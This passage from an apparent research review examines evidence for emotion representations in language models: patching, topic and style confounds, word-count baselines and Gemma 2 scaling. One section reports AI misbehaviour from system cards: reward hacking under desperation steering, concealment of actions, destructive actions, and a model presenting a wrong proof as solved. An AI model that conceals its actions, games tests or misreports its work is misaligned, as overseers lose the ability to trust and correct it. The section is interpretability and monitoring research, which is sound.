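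The patching experiments are harder to interpret. In activation patching, a researcher copies activations from a model's run on one text into its run on another and checks whether the answer changes. Keeman copied activations from keyword texts into runs on the vignettes. When both texts had the same emotion, 75% to 87.5% of patches succeeded, based on 8 pairs. When the emotions differed, all 17 patches succeeded. Keeman concludes that the patch carries a general signal that the text is emotional, and that the model determines which emotion from the vignette.

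This conclusion depends on how success is defined. Keeman defines it as a shift towards the emotion of the source text, so a perfect score on mismatched pairs would mean that the patch carried a specific emotion. Keeman's reading would hold only if the model named the vignette's own emotion instead. The patches that worked best for mismatched pairs may also have simply overwritten the answer, since they were more than halfway through the network, at the last token before the answer. The patching results are therefore weak evidence that detection and categorisation are separate mechanisms.

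The study also has only twelve vignettes per emotion, all written by one person, and no panel of readers checked which emotion each conveys. The smallest model has over a billion parameters and already detects affect perfectly, so the results show only that detection begins at or below that size, at least for these texts.

### A larger set of matched texts

Keeman's follow-up, *AIPsy-Affect*, provides 480 texts for other researchers to use but no new findings about how models process emotion. It contains 192 keyword-free vignettes across six topics, 192 matched neutral texts, 48 milder vignettes and 48 vivid neutral narratives. In one vignette about rage, a father finds his daughter's college fund empty and his brother's signature on six withdrawals. In the neutral version, which has almost the same people, objects and length, the brother co-signed the account and the balance has grown by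 4%.

The matching removes emotion words but not every lexical cue. A word-list sentiment scorer still separated the emotional texts from the neutral ones, because the emotional texts contain more words such as "death" and "wrong". A probe could use the same cues.

Keeman also tried a small transformer trained to classify emotions. It gave the vignettes an average probability of .44 of being emotional, against .29 for the milder vignettes and .24 for the neutral texts. It picked the intended emotion in only 5.2% of the vignettes, compared with 82.5% of the keyword texts. Keeman takes this as further evidence that detecting emotion is separate from categorising it. But the classifier's seven labels can't match eight target emotions one to one, and it tended to favour disgust for most of the targets. Without human answers, it's also hard to know how many of the intended emotions can be identified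 from the text.

Some of the earlier weaknesses remain, since Keeman again wrote all the vignettes, in English and in the third person. Keeman also warns that the texts for loathing may contain indirect verbal cues, and that the positive vignettes may simply be more engaging than their neutral versions.

### Topic

A researcher can test whether an emotion vector tracks topic rather than emotion by extracting it from texts that cover several topics for each emotion, then checking whether it works on a topic left out of the extraction. Balancing topics during extraction, as Anthropic did, helps but doesn't replace this check.

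In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman tested whether six models group vignettes by emotion even when the situations differ, such as grief over a death and grief over a ruined career. The test covered eight emotions, and none of the 48 results was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The two strongest results were both for grief, in Llama 3 8B Instruct (uncorrected p = .006) and the Gemma 2 9B base model (uncorrected p = .004).

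These null results are weak evidence either way. Keeman estimates that the test had a 20% to 40% chance of detecting differences as small as most of those it found, and that a proper test needs about 12 vignettes for each pairing of emotion and topic. The follow-up set doubles the number of topics but still has four vignettes per pairing. That gives 24 vignettes per emotion, rather than the 36 Keeman calculated were needed.

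A simpler check would be to train the probe on some topics and test it on another. Keeman's cross-validation balanced the emotions in each split but did not hold out a topic. The high categorisation scores could therefore come partly from links between particular topics and emotions.

Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, offer better evidence on this point because they tested vectors on texts very different from those used to extract them. They extracted vectors for six emotions from text that a language model had generated, then applied them to crowdsourced texts, dialogues and tweets. For each pair of texts, one with the target emotion and one without, they checked whether the vector gave the first a higher score. Guessing would be right half the time.

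In Llama 3.1 8B, the transferred vectors were right for 86% to 97% of the crowdsourced pairs, 77% to 96% of the dialogues and 76% to 86% of the tweets, depending on the emotion. They did about as well as vectors extracted from each collection itself. No single topic, and probably no single way of writing, could explain this accuracy across collections. The figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best layer for each emotion and collection. Keywords could also still explain the results, since they probably occur in all of these collections.

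Sofroniew and colleagues kept the topic fixed in a different way. In their two prompts, a user says a ten-year marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then mentions a big anniversary party in identical words. In late layers, the "happy" vector remained higher in the good version during the sentence about the party. Both prompts are about the same marriage and party, so topic can't explain the difference.

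### Style

Style is harder to separate from emotion because writers usually match their style to the event, describing funerals slowly and quietly and parties with exclamation marks. To separate the two, a researcher has to write combinations that writers normally avoid, such as a funeral described with exclamation marks.

Suppose a researcher writes four versions of a story about a sick dog. The dog dies in two of them and recovers in the other two. For each outcome, one version has a gloomy telling and the other a cheerful one. The invented scores on a sadness vector are:

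| | Gloomy telling | Cheerful telling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sad event | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Happy event | −1.4 | −1.8 | −1.6 |
| Average | 0.3 | −0.1 | |

The event effect is the difference between the row averages, 1.8 − (−1.6) = 3.4. The style effect is the difference between the column averages, 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4. This vector responds mainly to what happened in the story and slightly to the writing style.

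In the reverse pattern, the sad event with a cheerful telling scores −1.4 and the happy event with a gloomy telling scores 1.6. The event effect is then 0.4 and the style effect 3.4, so the vector mostly detects gloomy prose. A researcher with only ordinary stories couldn't tell whether the vector tracked the event or the prose, because nearly all such stories combine sad events with gloomy tellings or happy events with cheerful ones. The difference between those two combinations is 2.0 − (−1.8) = 3.8 in both patterns.

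A real experiment would need many events and several writers. A gloomy telling can express the narrator's own sadness, which would make a style effect partly an emotion effect. The researcher could reduce this problem by using a neutral narrator and varying features such as sentence length and imagery. Looking at each row separately would also help, since averaging would dilute a style effect that appears only for sad events.

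None of the emotion-vector studies discussed here varies an event independently of how it is told, though some come close. Sofroniew and colleagues found a representation of "deflected" emotion, which covers characters who stay outwardly calm when anger would be normal. This separates a character's feeling from its expression, but not an event from the prose that describes it. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the arousal axis depended on which model had written the stories. That could be an effect of style, but the two models may also have chosen different events.

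Keeman tested one narrow version of the stylistic confound. The emotional vignettes are more detailed than the neutral ones, so the probe might have detected vivid writing instead of emotion. Keeman therefore wrote 24 vivid texts without emotional content, about subjects such as watchmaking, tidal flats and a printing press. In *Whether, Not Which*, the probe for Llama 3.2 1B Instruct gave these texts an average probability of .04 of being emotional, compared with .999 for the emotional vignettes. It classified none of the 24 as emotional, and the highest score was .34, for a description of a barren salt flat.

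The average also varied with depth. It was .32 at the embedding layer, where the probe's input contains little more than the words themselves, and some of the vivid texts passed .5. The average fell below .17 by layer 7 and reached .04 at layer 10. The layers in between apparently resolve cues that are ambiguous in single words.

This is good evidence against vividness as the explanation, but only for one model. It doesn't rule out other aspects of style, such as gloomy rhythm. The vivid texts also contain no human stakes, danger or urgency, so a probe that detected people in trouble would also have passed the test.

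### Changing the danger but not the wording

Changing only a number in a prompt can control for words, topic and style together. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote prompts with a blank for the number. In one, a user says they have taken some amount of the painkiller Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rises, the situation becomes more frightening while the rest of the text stays the same. They measured the vectors at the colon after "Assistant", just before the model's reply.

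In another version, a cheerful user says they feel great, their pain is gone, and they want help getting more of the drug. The researchers compared a dose of 1,000 milligrams with a life-threatening dose of 8,000. In early layers, the "terrified" vector showed no clear difference at the digit that changed. In later layers, it was more active for the larger dose, and the gap peaked at the colon before the reply. The user's words are cheerful at both doses, so neither keywords nor tone can explain the result.

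A vector might still respond to large numbers rather than danger. To rule this out, some prompts should use a quantity for which larger is better, such as how many months' rent a user has saved.

The test is also hard to use for comparing models of different sizes. A small model may fail because it hasn't learned how much Tylenol is dangerous, even if it has a good representation of fear. A fair version for small models would use dangers that they have demonstrably learned, perhaps the height of a fall.

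### Whose emotion the vector represents

The cheerful user isn't afraid of the overdose, so the "terrified" vector cannot be tracking their feelings. Sofroniew and colleagues examined more directly whose emotion the vectors represent.

One study used eight prompts in which the user's feeling should differ from the assistant's, such as one from an angry user who calls the last answer useless. It compared scores on the emotion vectors at the end of the user's message with scores at the colon before the reply. The two sets of scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of .11, so the vectors don't simply carry the user's emotion forward. The scores at the colon also predicted the emotional content of the reply better, with a correlation of .87 compared with .59 for the earlier scores.

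In another test, the researchers wrote 16 short texts in which two people feel different emotions and a later sentence mentions them both. When that sentence mentioned a calm friend, for example, the vector for calm rose in later layers while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. This ability, which the previous section called character tracking, needs more than word counts, because a vector that tracked only which emotion words had appeared would not change with the person mentioned. But the texts name the emotions, so they test whether the model can link a stated emotion to a person, not whether it can infer one.

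Sofroniew and colleagues also extracted vectors from dialogues in which they set each speaker's emotion separately. The vectors for the current speaker's emotions were nearly at right angles to those for the other speaker's, but the emotions within each set were arranged in much the same way. The distinction depended on who was speaking, not on which speaker was the human or the assistant. A study that uses only story-based vectors could therefore miss the other speaker's emotion, even in a model that represents it.

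### Situations

None of these tests separates emotion from situation. A dangerous dose is also frightening, so a vector that tracked danger rather than fear would respond the same way. Matched pairs have the same problem, because Keeman wrote the neutral versions of vignettes by removing the stakes, threats, violations and losses, which are features of the situation.

In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) develops this into a general objection. Peiris argues that a model's representations may be organised around features of a situation, such as how constrained an agent is, how likely it is to be watched, which actions are available and whether the consequences are reversible. Human writers describe such situations in emotional language, so vectors extracted from emotional stories would then pick up part of the situation. Steering with them would work to the extent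 that emotion and situation are correlated.

In geometric terms, let $s$ be the direction of some situational feature. It splits into a part inside the space spanned by the 171 emotion vectors and a part at right angles to it:

$$s=s_{E}+s_{\perp}$$

Emotion probes respond to $s_E$ but not at all to $s_\perp$. Peiris gives an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report on a newer and more capable model. One feature in that model responds to unsafe and risky code. The emotion vectors closest to it represent unpleasant, activated emotions, and their cosine similarity with it is about 0.13, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Squaring this gives about 0.017, so no single emotion vector captures more than 2% of the feature, though all 171 together could capture more.

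Most of Peiris's evidence comes from the same system card. Steering towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common, while steering towards negative ones made them rarer. A vector for perfectionism, a personality trait, had the same restraining effect as one for paranoia. Peiris suggests that both put the model into a cautious, risk-aware context. That is possible, but two different states can also have the same effect on behaviour. For example, fear and conscientiousness both make people careful.

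In another case, the "desperate" vector rose while the model tried to complete an impossible proof, and fell when it settled on a trivial trick. As the model presented its final answer, vectors for hope and satisfaction rose, although the proof was wrong. Peiris finds this odd if the vectors represent emotions, because the model had achieved nothing. But people also feel satisfied when they wrongly believe they have solved a problem. Peiris's objection would be stronger with independent evidence that the model represented its proof as wrong.

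Peiris also points out that steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards desperation increased reward hacking without visible desperation in the text. Reward hacking means passing a task's tests with a trick instead of solving the task. Steering the model away from calm also increased reward hacking, but then the text contained capital letters and agitated outbursts. Peiris argues that an emotion driving the behaviour should show in the text. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude instead that an emotion representation can affect behaviour without affecting tone. People can act out of desperation while sounding composed, so the result doesn't clearly favour either side.

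Peiris proposes a test on episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed its actions. According to Peiris, Anthropic analysed these episodes with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features without using emotion labels, but did not report emotion-vector scores for them. If the emotion vectors stayed flat while the concealment features were active, the representations behind this behaviour would lie outside the emotion space. If the emotion vectors showed a clear pattern that matched those features, that would support the emotional interpretation. Peiris also suggests checking whether the features linked to reward hacking become active before the "desperate" vector does. If they do, desperation would look more like a by-product than a cause.

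These tests would show how much the emotion vectors miss, which matters to anyone who wants to monitor a model with them, but not what the vectors represent when they are active. Sofroniew and colleagues already accepted that emotion representations are not the only causes of such behaviour, so finding no change in the vectors' activation during concealment would be compatible with their account.

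Researchers could test what the vectors represent by keeping the situation fixed and changing the feeling. For example, two tenants get the same eviction notice, but one has been longing for an excuse to leave. A vector for distress should activate only for the other tenant, while a vector for losing a home should activate for both. Because someone could object that the tenants' wishes are part of their situations, the researchers would have to list the situational features in advance, perhaps starting from Peiris's, and match the texts on all of them.

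The two readings may also be more similar than they seem. Appraisal theories in psychology hold that emotions arise from evaluations of a situation, such as whether it threatens a person's goals and whether the person can do anything about it. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Tak and colleagues (2025) as finding emotion representations organised in line with these theories. If such evaluations are part of what an emotion is, a vector that tracks them is at least partly emotional, while a vector that tracks only danger, with no link to anyone's goals, is not.

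### Grades of evidence

These tests can be ranked from weaker to stronger evidence, but a vector that passes a stronger test has not necessarily passed the weaker ones. For example, a vector can steer a model's output without having passed a keyword-free test. Comparisons between small and large models should use the same grade of evidence for both.

1. Separable labels. A probe tells emotions apart in texts that it didn't train on. This shows that the activations contain some usable difference, which could come from any of the four confounds.

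2. Selectivity. The probe does much better on emotions than on a control task with arbitrary labels. The success is then unlikely to come from the probe's own capacity to memorise, but all four confounds remain.

3. Keyword-free text. The probe works on matched pairs without emotion words. *Whether, Not Which* reaches this grade for models from 1B to 9B. Related words, topic, style and situation could still contribute.

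4. Transfer. The vector works on new topics and genres, and on events with an unusual telling. Maheswaran and Desarkar show transfer between collections, but not with topic and style varied independently.

5. Sensitivity to meaning. The vector responds correctly to negation, to a changed dose or to a different person, while most of the wording stays the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passes such tests. They make words, topic and style unlikely explanations, but a situational reading is still possible.

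6. Causal effects. Steering with the vector changes the output in the expected direction. This shows that the direction can influence the model. The intervention may still work through a correlated feature, or by disrupting the model in some general way.

7. Controlled causal effects. Changing the emotion direction has a larger effect on emotional output than an equal change to a random, stylistic or situational direction, and has little effect on unrelated tasks. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, meet part of this standard in two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. They removed the space spanned by eight emotion directions and measured how well the models still classified the sentiment of tweets. Accuracy fell by 2.39 percentage points more than after removing matched random spaces in the smaller model, and by 1.10 points more in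 the larger one. The comparison rules out general damage from deleting any space of that kind. A comparison with stylistic and situational directions would be needed to show that the effect is specific to emotion.

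## How much emotional structure word statistics already contain

A valence axis in a model's activations may reflect the words in the text more than the model's processing of them. Words for pleasant emotions tend to appear near words like "wedding" and "gift", and words for unpleasant emotions near words like "illness" and "quarrel". Researchers need to know how much a program can recover from word counts or a lookup table before they can judge what a model's layers add and how large a model has to be.

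### How valence arises from co-occurrence

Turney and Littman (2003), in *Measuring Praise and Criticism*, inferred whether a word expresses praise or criticism from the words that occur near it. They picked seven positive seed words, including "good", "excellent" and "fortunate", and seven negative ones, including "bad", "poor" and "unfortunate". A word's score is its total association with the positive seeds minus its total association with the negative ones:

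$$\mathrm{SO}(w)=\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{positive}}\mathrm{PMI}(w,p)-\sum_{n\,\in\,\text{negative}}\mathrm{PMI}(w,n),\qquad \mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log_2\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

PMI (pointwise mutual information) is the same quantity that Huh and colleagues derive for their idealised learner, except for the base of the logarithm. It is negative when two words occur together less often than they would by chance.

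Suppose, with invented figures, that a collection contains a million ten-word stretches of text. The only two seed words are "good", which occurs in 20,000 stretches, and "bad", which occurs in 10,000. "Cosy", "carpet" and "damp" each occur in 1,000. If words were placed at random, each of these three would share about 20 stretches with "good" and 10 with "bad".

| Word | Shared with "good" | PMI with "good" | Shared with "bad" | PMI with "bad" | Score |
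|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosy | 80 | 2 | 5 | −1 | 3 |
| Carpet | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Damp | 10 | −1 | 40 | 2 | −3 |

The program has ordered the three words by pleasantness without any information about what they mean, but it needs a lot of text. In a collection a hundred times smaller, "cosy" would occur in only 10 stretches, and by chance we would expect 0.2 of them to contain "good" as well. A single shared stretch would then give a PMI of log₂(1/0.2), or about 2.3, which is higher than the value of 2 in the full collection. That stretch could be a sentence about a good mile's walk to a cosy inn, where "good" describes the distance.

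Turney and Littman got their counts from AltaVista, a search engine that indexed about 350 million English web pages, which they estimated contained at least a hundred billion words. They tested the method on 3,596 words that a standard lexicon marks as positive or negative. It classified 82.8% correctly, whereas calling every word negative would have scored 55%. When the program could skip mild words, accuracy rose above 95%. An earlier report on the method, *Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Orientation from a Hundred-Billion-Word Corpus*, gives 80% on the same words. In a small test with 28 words, 25 people did better, agreeing with the reference labels 94% of the time.

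Turney and Littman also averaged the word scores over whole sentences from bank reviews. In one example, a reviewer sarcastically recommends a bank only to people who enjoy "a stranger's warm, sweaty hands in your pockets". The sentence was rated positive, mostly because of "warm", and scored higher than two of the three sincere compliments in the sample. Word scores capture the valence of individual words but not how a sentence uses them.

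### Affect among the main dimensions of word meaning

Osgood and his colleagues asked people to rate words on scales such as good/bad, strong/weak and fast/slow, then used factor analysis, a relative of principal component analysis, to find what the ratings had in common. Most of the variation came from three factors, evaluation, potency and activity, which psychologists now usually call valence, dominance and arousal. The same three factors appeared when people rated paintings, sculptures and sonar signals. They were not always independent. In ratings of political concepts, those rated as good also tended to be rated as active and powerful.

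Hollis and Westbury (*The principals of meaning*, 2016) looked for these factors in word embeddings, which are fixed vectors that a program learns for each word. They used vectors that Google had trained on news text with the skip-gram method, in which a small neural network learns to predict the words around a given word. This method is closely related to counting which words occur together. They cite a proof by Levy and Goldberg that, with enough training, skip-gram vectors are a compressed version of the table of pointwise mutual information between words and their contexts.

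Each vector had 300 numbers, and the analysis covered 12,344 words with human ratings. The individual numbers were hard to interpret, since 208 of them correlated reliably with valence and 175 with arousal. Principal components were easier to interpret. The first correlated with word frequency (r = .42), the second with concreteness (.64), the fifth with valence (.50) and the seventh with dominance (.38), but none met the criteria for an arousal label.

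The vectors do contain information about arousal. Valence correlated reliably with 38 components and arousal with 37, and Hollis and Westbury cite several studies that accurately predicted arousal ratings from co-occurrence vectors. The information seems to be spread thinly over many components. *Semi-Supervised Affective Meaning Lexicon Expansion Using Semantic and Distributed Word Representations* (2017) also inferred ratings on all three of Osgood's factors from word representations. Its results were best for evaluation and worst for potency, with activity, the factor closest to arousal, in between.

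### The two Gemma 2 studies

Hollowell's two studies from 2026 are the best evidence on how much emotional structure language models have before any layer runs. In the first, Hollowell applied Anthropic's method to the base version of Gemma 2 27B, keeping every choice that Sofroniew and colleagues had disclosed except the model. Hollowell took activations from layer 31 of 46, about two-thirds of the way through. Gemma differs from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in developer, architecture and training stage, so the study can show that a result carries over, but if one doesn't, it can't show which difference is responsible.

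Valence carried over, correlating with human ratings at .72, against .81 for Claude. With only 45 rated emotions, the 95% interval around .72 runs from .54 to .85, so the gap could easily be chance. Arousal correlated at .67, almost exactly as in Claude, but Hollowell does not count it as replicated because the study required an axis to be stable across depths and across sets of emotions, and arousal was not stable across either.

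For the second study, Hollowell ran the same procedure on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B. All six models received identical raw text, with no chat formatting even for the tuned versions, and the analysis layer was again about two-thirds of the way through each model. Hollowell preregistered the study, recording in advance the measures, the predicted directions and the smallest effects that would count. However, the results for base 27B were already known, and Hollowell settled some details of the tests only after extracting data from the other five models. One registered prediction was that valence would be present in every embedding table and that the layers would build arousal.

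Both studies used the 205,200 stories that Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write, along with 500 neutral dialogues for the cleaning step. Because every model was given the same stories, differences in writing can't affect the comparison between models. But similarities among the six models might come from how Claude writes about emotion, and the results describe how Gemma represents that writing rather than emotional text in general.

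Hollowell did one check on text from other sources, using 723 documents from public collections. Emotions whose vectors pointed in similar directions also tended to be active on the same tokens, with a correlation of .91 between the two measures across all pairs of emotions. The documents were the ones that activated the vectors most strongly, so the result provides little evidence about ordinary text.

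### What the embedding tables contain

To measure the structure in an embedding table, Hollowell averaged the fixed vectors for a story's tokens from the 50th token on. The rest of the procedure was the same as for the layers. No layer runs, so word order and context have no effect.

In all six models, the first component of the emotion vectors from the table correlated with human valence ratings at .48 to .51, accounting for about a quarter of the variance in the ratings. At the analysis layer, the correlation was .71 to .78, accounting for half to three-fifths of the variance.

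The second component of the table vectors correlated with arousal at only .12 to .18, compared with .36 to .67 at the analysis layer. Even the low table figures overstate the relationship, because Hollowell flips each axis to agree with the ratings. This rules out negative correlations, and with 45 emotions a random axis flipped this way would average about .12. With two larger sets of ratings, covering 161 and 126 of the emotions, the tables' correlation with arousal fell to between .00 and .09, while their correlation with valence stayed at about .50.

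The valence result depends on cleaning in the smaller models:

| Base model | Valence, uncleaned | Valence, cleaned | Arousal, uncleaned | Arousal, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | .030 | .485 | .195 | .125 |
| Gemma 2 9B | .063 | .507 | .315 | .150 |
| Gemma 2 27B | .378 | .479 | .282 | .179 |

The tuned versions differ from these values by at most .024. Without cleaning, the first component in the 2B and 9B tables barely correlates with valence. Hollowell suggests that general properties of tokens dominate it, which would fit the skip-gram vectors, where the first component tracked word frequency. The correlation uses only the first component, so a later component of the uncleaned vectors might still track valence.

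The cleaning seems unlikely to have created the valence axis, because it uses only emotionally neutral dialogues and no ratings. Hollowell also points out that cleaning lowered the arousal correlations, so it doesn't simply raise every score. But this means the near-absence of arousal from the tables is partly a result of the cleaning. Before cleaning, the arousal correlation for 9B was .315, which would pass the usual significance threshold for 45 emotions if it were the only test.

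The tables also contain finer structure. In the 27B table, the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" already had a cosine similarity of .960, compared with .987 at the analysis layer. Hollowell also compared the full pattern of similarities among the 171 emotions in the table and early layers with the pattern at the analysis layer. The match was .882 for the table and averaged .887 for the first twelve layers, so the early layers barely changed it.

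Hollowell reports that Zhang and Zhong (2025) found that emotion probes performed at chance on the embedding of a text's last token. This is compatible with probes succeeding on an average over a whole story, because the last token's embedding reflects only that token, which may be a full stop, while the average includes the valence of every word in the story.

### What the layers add to arousal

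Hollowell concludes from the 27B results that the network has to build its representation of arousal itself. The base model's layer-by-layer results support a weaker version of that conclusion. The valence correlation was already around .5 in the early layers and settled near .73 from layer 27 on. Arousal's correlation with the second component changed sign several times before layer 27, then stayed positive, reaching .67 at layer 31 and .74 at layer 38.

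The embedding tables may still contain arousal even though their second component correlates weakly with it. At layer 26, the second component alone correlated with arousal at .41, but the best combination of the second and third reached .71, because most of the information lay between the two. The same could be true of the tables, particularly since other researchers have predicted arousal ratings from static word vectors. A researcher could check this by fitting arousal ratings to the first ten or so components of the table vectors and testing the fit on held-out emotions. Without that test, the results establish that the layers make arousal one of the main axes, but not that they create it.

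Hollowell mentions the possible explanation, without claiming to have tested it, that valence may depend on words while arousal depends on situations. A pounding heart or a shout can accompany terror or joy, so the same words appear at both ends of the valence axis. Someone reading "she screamed" needs the rest of the scene to know which emotion it is. It is less clear why they would need the scene to judge arousal, since "screamed" suggests high arousal either way.

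### A baseline that only counts words

Hollowell's second study also includes a bag-of-words baseline. Unlike an embedding table, which is still part of a trained model, this baseline represents each text only by how often each word occurs in it and contains nothing learned from any other text.

Hollowell fitted maps that turn one model's emotion vectors into another's by rotating and rescaling the whole set. He fitted each map on about 137 of the 171 emotions, then tested whether it placed each remaining emotion closest to its own vector in the other model. At the analysis layer, the maps passed this test almost every time. As a baseline check, Hollowell refitted the maps to vectors from the embedding tables alone, and they passed for every emotion and every pair of models.

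In that test, both models' vectors came from the same stories. Hollowell therefore split the 100 topics in half and took one model's vectors from the first half and the other model's from the second. The maps now matched 87.1% to 91.8% of the emotions, depending on the pair, compared with 0.6% for guessing.

Hollowell also compared the two halves using only word counts, with no language model or fitted map. This did about as well, matching 87.7% of the emotions in one direction and 88.3% in the other, and removing single-word emotion names did not change the result. The stories about each emotion use words distinctive enough to usually identify it among 171, even when the topics differ. Hollowell accepts that this limits what the maps can show about the models.

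A small model could therefore score near 88% on such stories just by tracking which words have occurred. Part of the bag-of-words baseline's 88% may come from Claude's repeated word choices. If Claude gives most angry characters a tight jaw, the word "jaw" will identify anger in any topic, but it would be less reliable in stories by a hundred human authors. Running the same baseline on human writing would show how much of the 88% is specific to Claude.

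The baseline doesn't show that the models rely only on word counts. Two methods can get the same score for different reasons, and this test was easy enough for counting to do well. The test also measured only whether emotions could be matched, not whether word counts produce a valence axis.

### Why an untrained network is a useful baseline

An untrained network has the same architecture as a trained one, but its parameters are still the random numbers it started with. Even though it has learned nothing, its emotion vectors would still have some meaning because the stories contain structure that random parameters can pass on.

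Let $f_e(w)$ be the share of word $w$ in the stories about emotion $e$, minus its average share over all emotions, and let $x_w$ be the word's vector in the embedding table. Before cleaning, the emotion vector from the table is $u_e=\sum_w f_e(w)\,x_w$. The similarity of two emotions then depends on

$$u_e\cdot u_{e'}=\sum_{w}\sum_{w'}f_e(w)\,f_{e'}(w')\;x_w\cdot x_{w'}$$

In a random embedding table, the vectors of two different words are almost at right angles, so $x_w\cdot x_{w'}$ is close to zero unless $w$ and $w'$ are the same word. The dot product of two emotion vectors is therefore roughly a constant times $\sum_w f_e(w)f_{e'}(w)$, which depends only on word counts. In a table as wide as Gemma 2 2B's, the cosine similarities would typically differ from the bag-of-words values by about .02, so an untrained table reproduces the bag-of-words arrangement of the emotions almost exactly.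 If pleasant emotions share more words with one another than with unpleasant ones, the untrained table will also have a valence axis.

Training allows different words to contribute to the similarity between two emotions. Suppose stories about grief often contain "sobbing" and stories about despair often contain "weeping". This makes the two emotions more similar in a trained embedding table, where the two words have similar vectors, but not in a random one. The gap between a trained and an untrained table measures this contribution.

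Neither of Hollowell's studies reports results for an untrained network, so it's unclear how much of the .48 to .51 for valence comes from the trained tables and how much from the stories. The perfect matching between embedding tables has the same problem. Two unrelated random tables that receive the same stories will both come close to the same word-count arrangement, so a map between them would probably match most emotions too.

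In the nearest published control, Hollis and Westbury's skip-gram study shuffled the numbers within each word's vector and repeated the analysis. Only one of 2,400 correlations between vector positions and word properties remained significant (concreteness, r = .04). This shows that the valence in the original vectors came from training. It doesn't settle the question for emotion vectors, because a random vector for a single word carries no information about the word's meaning, while an average over 1,200 stories carries information about which words the stories contain.

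Even in an untrained network, the layers after the embedding table mix each token with earlier ones. Their activations therefore depend on word order and context, and a probe may find usable information in them. Comparing the same layer in the trained and untrained networks lets a researcher separate what the layers learned from what the architecture and the stories supply. Repeating the comparison with several random starting points for the untrained network would show how much the scores vary by chance.

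### Little computation, but a lot of text

These results make the capacity hypothesis hard to defend for the valence axis, at least if the threshold is in the billions of parameters. Looking up word vectors and averaging them recovers the axis moderately well and takes almost no computation. The skip-gram vectors that Hollis and Westbury analysed contain about 3.7 million numbers (12,344 words with 300 numbers each), and one of their leading components tracks valence. A study of a small transformer would therefore be more informative if it reported how much the model's valence axis improves on one taken from its own embedding table.

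Gemma 2's layers track valence ratings considerably better than its embedding table does, but it is not known why. The layers may strengthen the valence direction already in the table, or they may form a new direction that happens to track the same ratings. Hollowell did not measure the angle between the two directions, although the released vectors would allow it.

We can learn much less from these results about training data. Gemma's embedding tables are large, with about 590 million numbers in the 2B model and 1.2 billion in the 27B model, and Google trained them with the rest of each model on vast amounts of text. The simpler methods also relied on large text collections, including about a hundred billion words of web pages for Turney and Littman's counts. Reading valence from a finished table can thus take little computation even if learning it required a great deal of text. None of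 these studies varied the amount or variety of emotional writing in the training text, so they can't show whether a model trained on little of it would have a valence axis.

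## What changes as models get larger

An embedding table already supplies part of the valence axis, so extra parameters may add little to it. They could matter more for abilities that depend on context, such as identifying the emotion in a short comment. Researchers have examined the internal representations of models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Over this range, some measures barely change, while others rise by a few points or fall. The results differ partly because the studies took their measurements in different ways.

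### Valence and the spread of variance

Hollowell's study of Gemma 2 comes closest to a controlled comparison of model sizes, because it used the same stories for six models from one family. The table shows results measured about two-thirds of the way through each model's layers.

| Model | Valence correlation | Arousal correlation | First component's share of variance | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
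| 2B, base | .711 | .499 | 31.6% | 6.90 |
| 9B, base | .715 | .577 | 29.8% | 7.34 |
| 27B, base | .720 | .668 | 26.7% | 8.39 |
| 2B, instruction-tuned | .764 | .363 | 31.9% | 6.88 |
| 9B, instruction-tuned | .777 | .554 | 29.2% | 7.61 |
| 27B, instruction-tuned | .772 | .578 | 27.3% | 8.27 |

From 2B to 27B parameters, the valence correlation rose by less than .01 in both the base and the tuned models. On this measure, the 2B models order emotions by pleasantness about as well as the 27B models.

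The first component's share of variance fell by almost five percentage points as model size increased, in both the base and the tuned models, although Hollowell had predicted a modest rise. The share fell by about as much in the uncleaned vectors, so the cleaning step didn't cause the drop.

The participation ratio summarises how widely the variance is spread over all the components. If component $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of the variance, the ratio is

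$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

The ratio is 1 if one component has all the variance and 10 if ten components share it equally. A split of 75% and 25% between two components gives 1/(0.5625 + 0.0625) = 1.6. In the base models, the ratio rose from 6.90 in the smaller model to 8.39 in the larger one, which is equivalent to adding about 1.5 equally weighted components.

The higher participation ratio mostly reflects the fall in the first component's share, so it is not really a second finding. The first component accounts for most of the sum in the formula, contributing 0.100 of 0.145 at 2B and 0.071 of 0.119 at 27B. Its contribution fell by slightly more than the total did.

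Hollowell also used a method called TwoNN to estimate how many dimensions the vectors span locally. It compares each vector's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which tend to be more similar in spaces with more dimensions. The estimate was about 4.3 for every model. Both results can hold, much as a crumpled sheet of paper extends in three directions although any small patch of it is two-dimensional. Hollowell didn't calculate a margin of error for TwoNN or the participation ratio, so small differences in either could be noise.

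These changes do not make the larger models better or worse at representing emotion. The 2B models would rank highest if a dominant valence axis were taken as the sign of a well-formed emotion space.

### Arousal and the choice of layer

In the table, arousal seems to improve most with model size. Its correlation with the second component rose by .168 from 2B to 27B in the base models and by .215 in the tuned ones. Both increases exceed .15, the smallest change Hollowell had decided in advance to count.

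Neither increase was significant in the preregistered test (p = .24 and p = .20). However, that test assumes the two correlations come from separate sets of emotions, when both use the same 45. Hollowell therefore also resampled the 45 emotions many times and recomputed every correlation on each sample. The resulting p-value for the base models was about .00001, which would normally count as very strong evidence.

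But the increase in the base models depends on a rounding decision. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, and two-thirds of 26 is 17.33, so Hollowell analysed layer 17. Rounding up would have given layer 18, which the preregistration included as a check. At layer 18, the 2B base model's arousal correlation is .656 instead of .499, so the increase from 2B to 27B shrinks from .168 to .012 and is not significant on the resampling test (p = .50). In the tuned models, the increase shrinks to .119 but remains significant (p = .0004).

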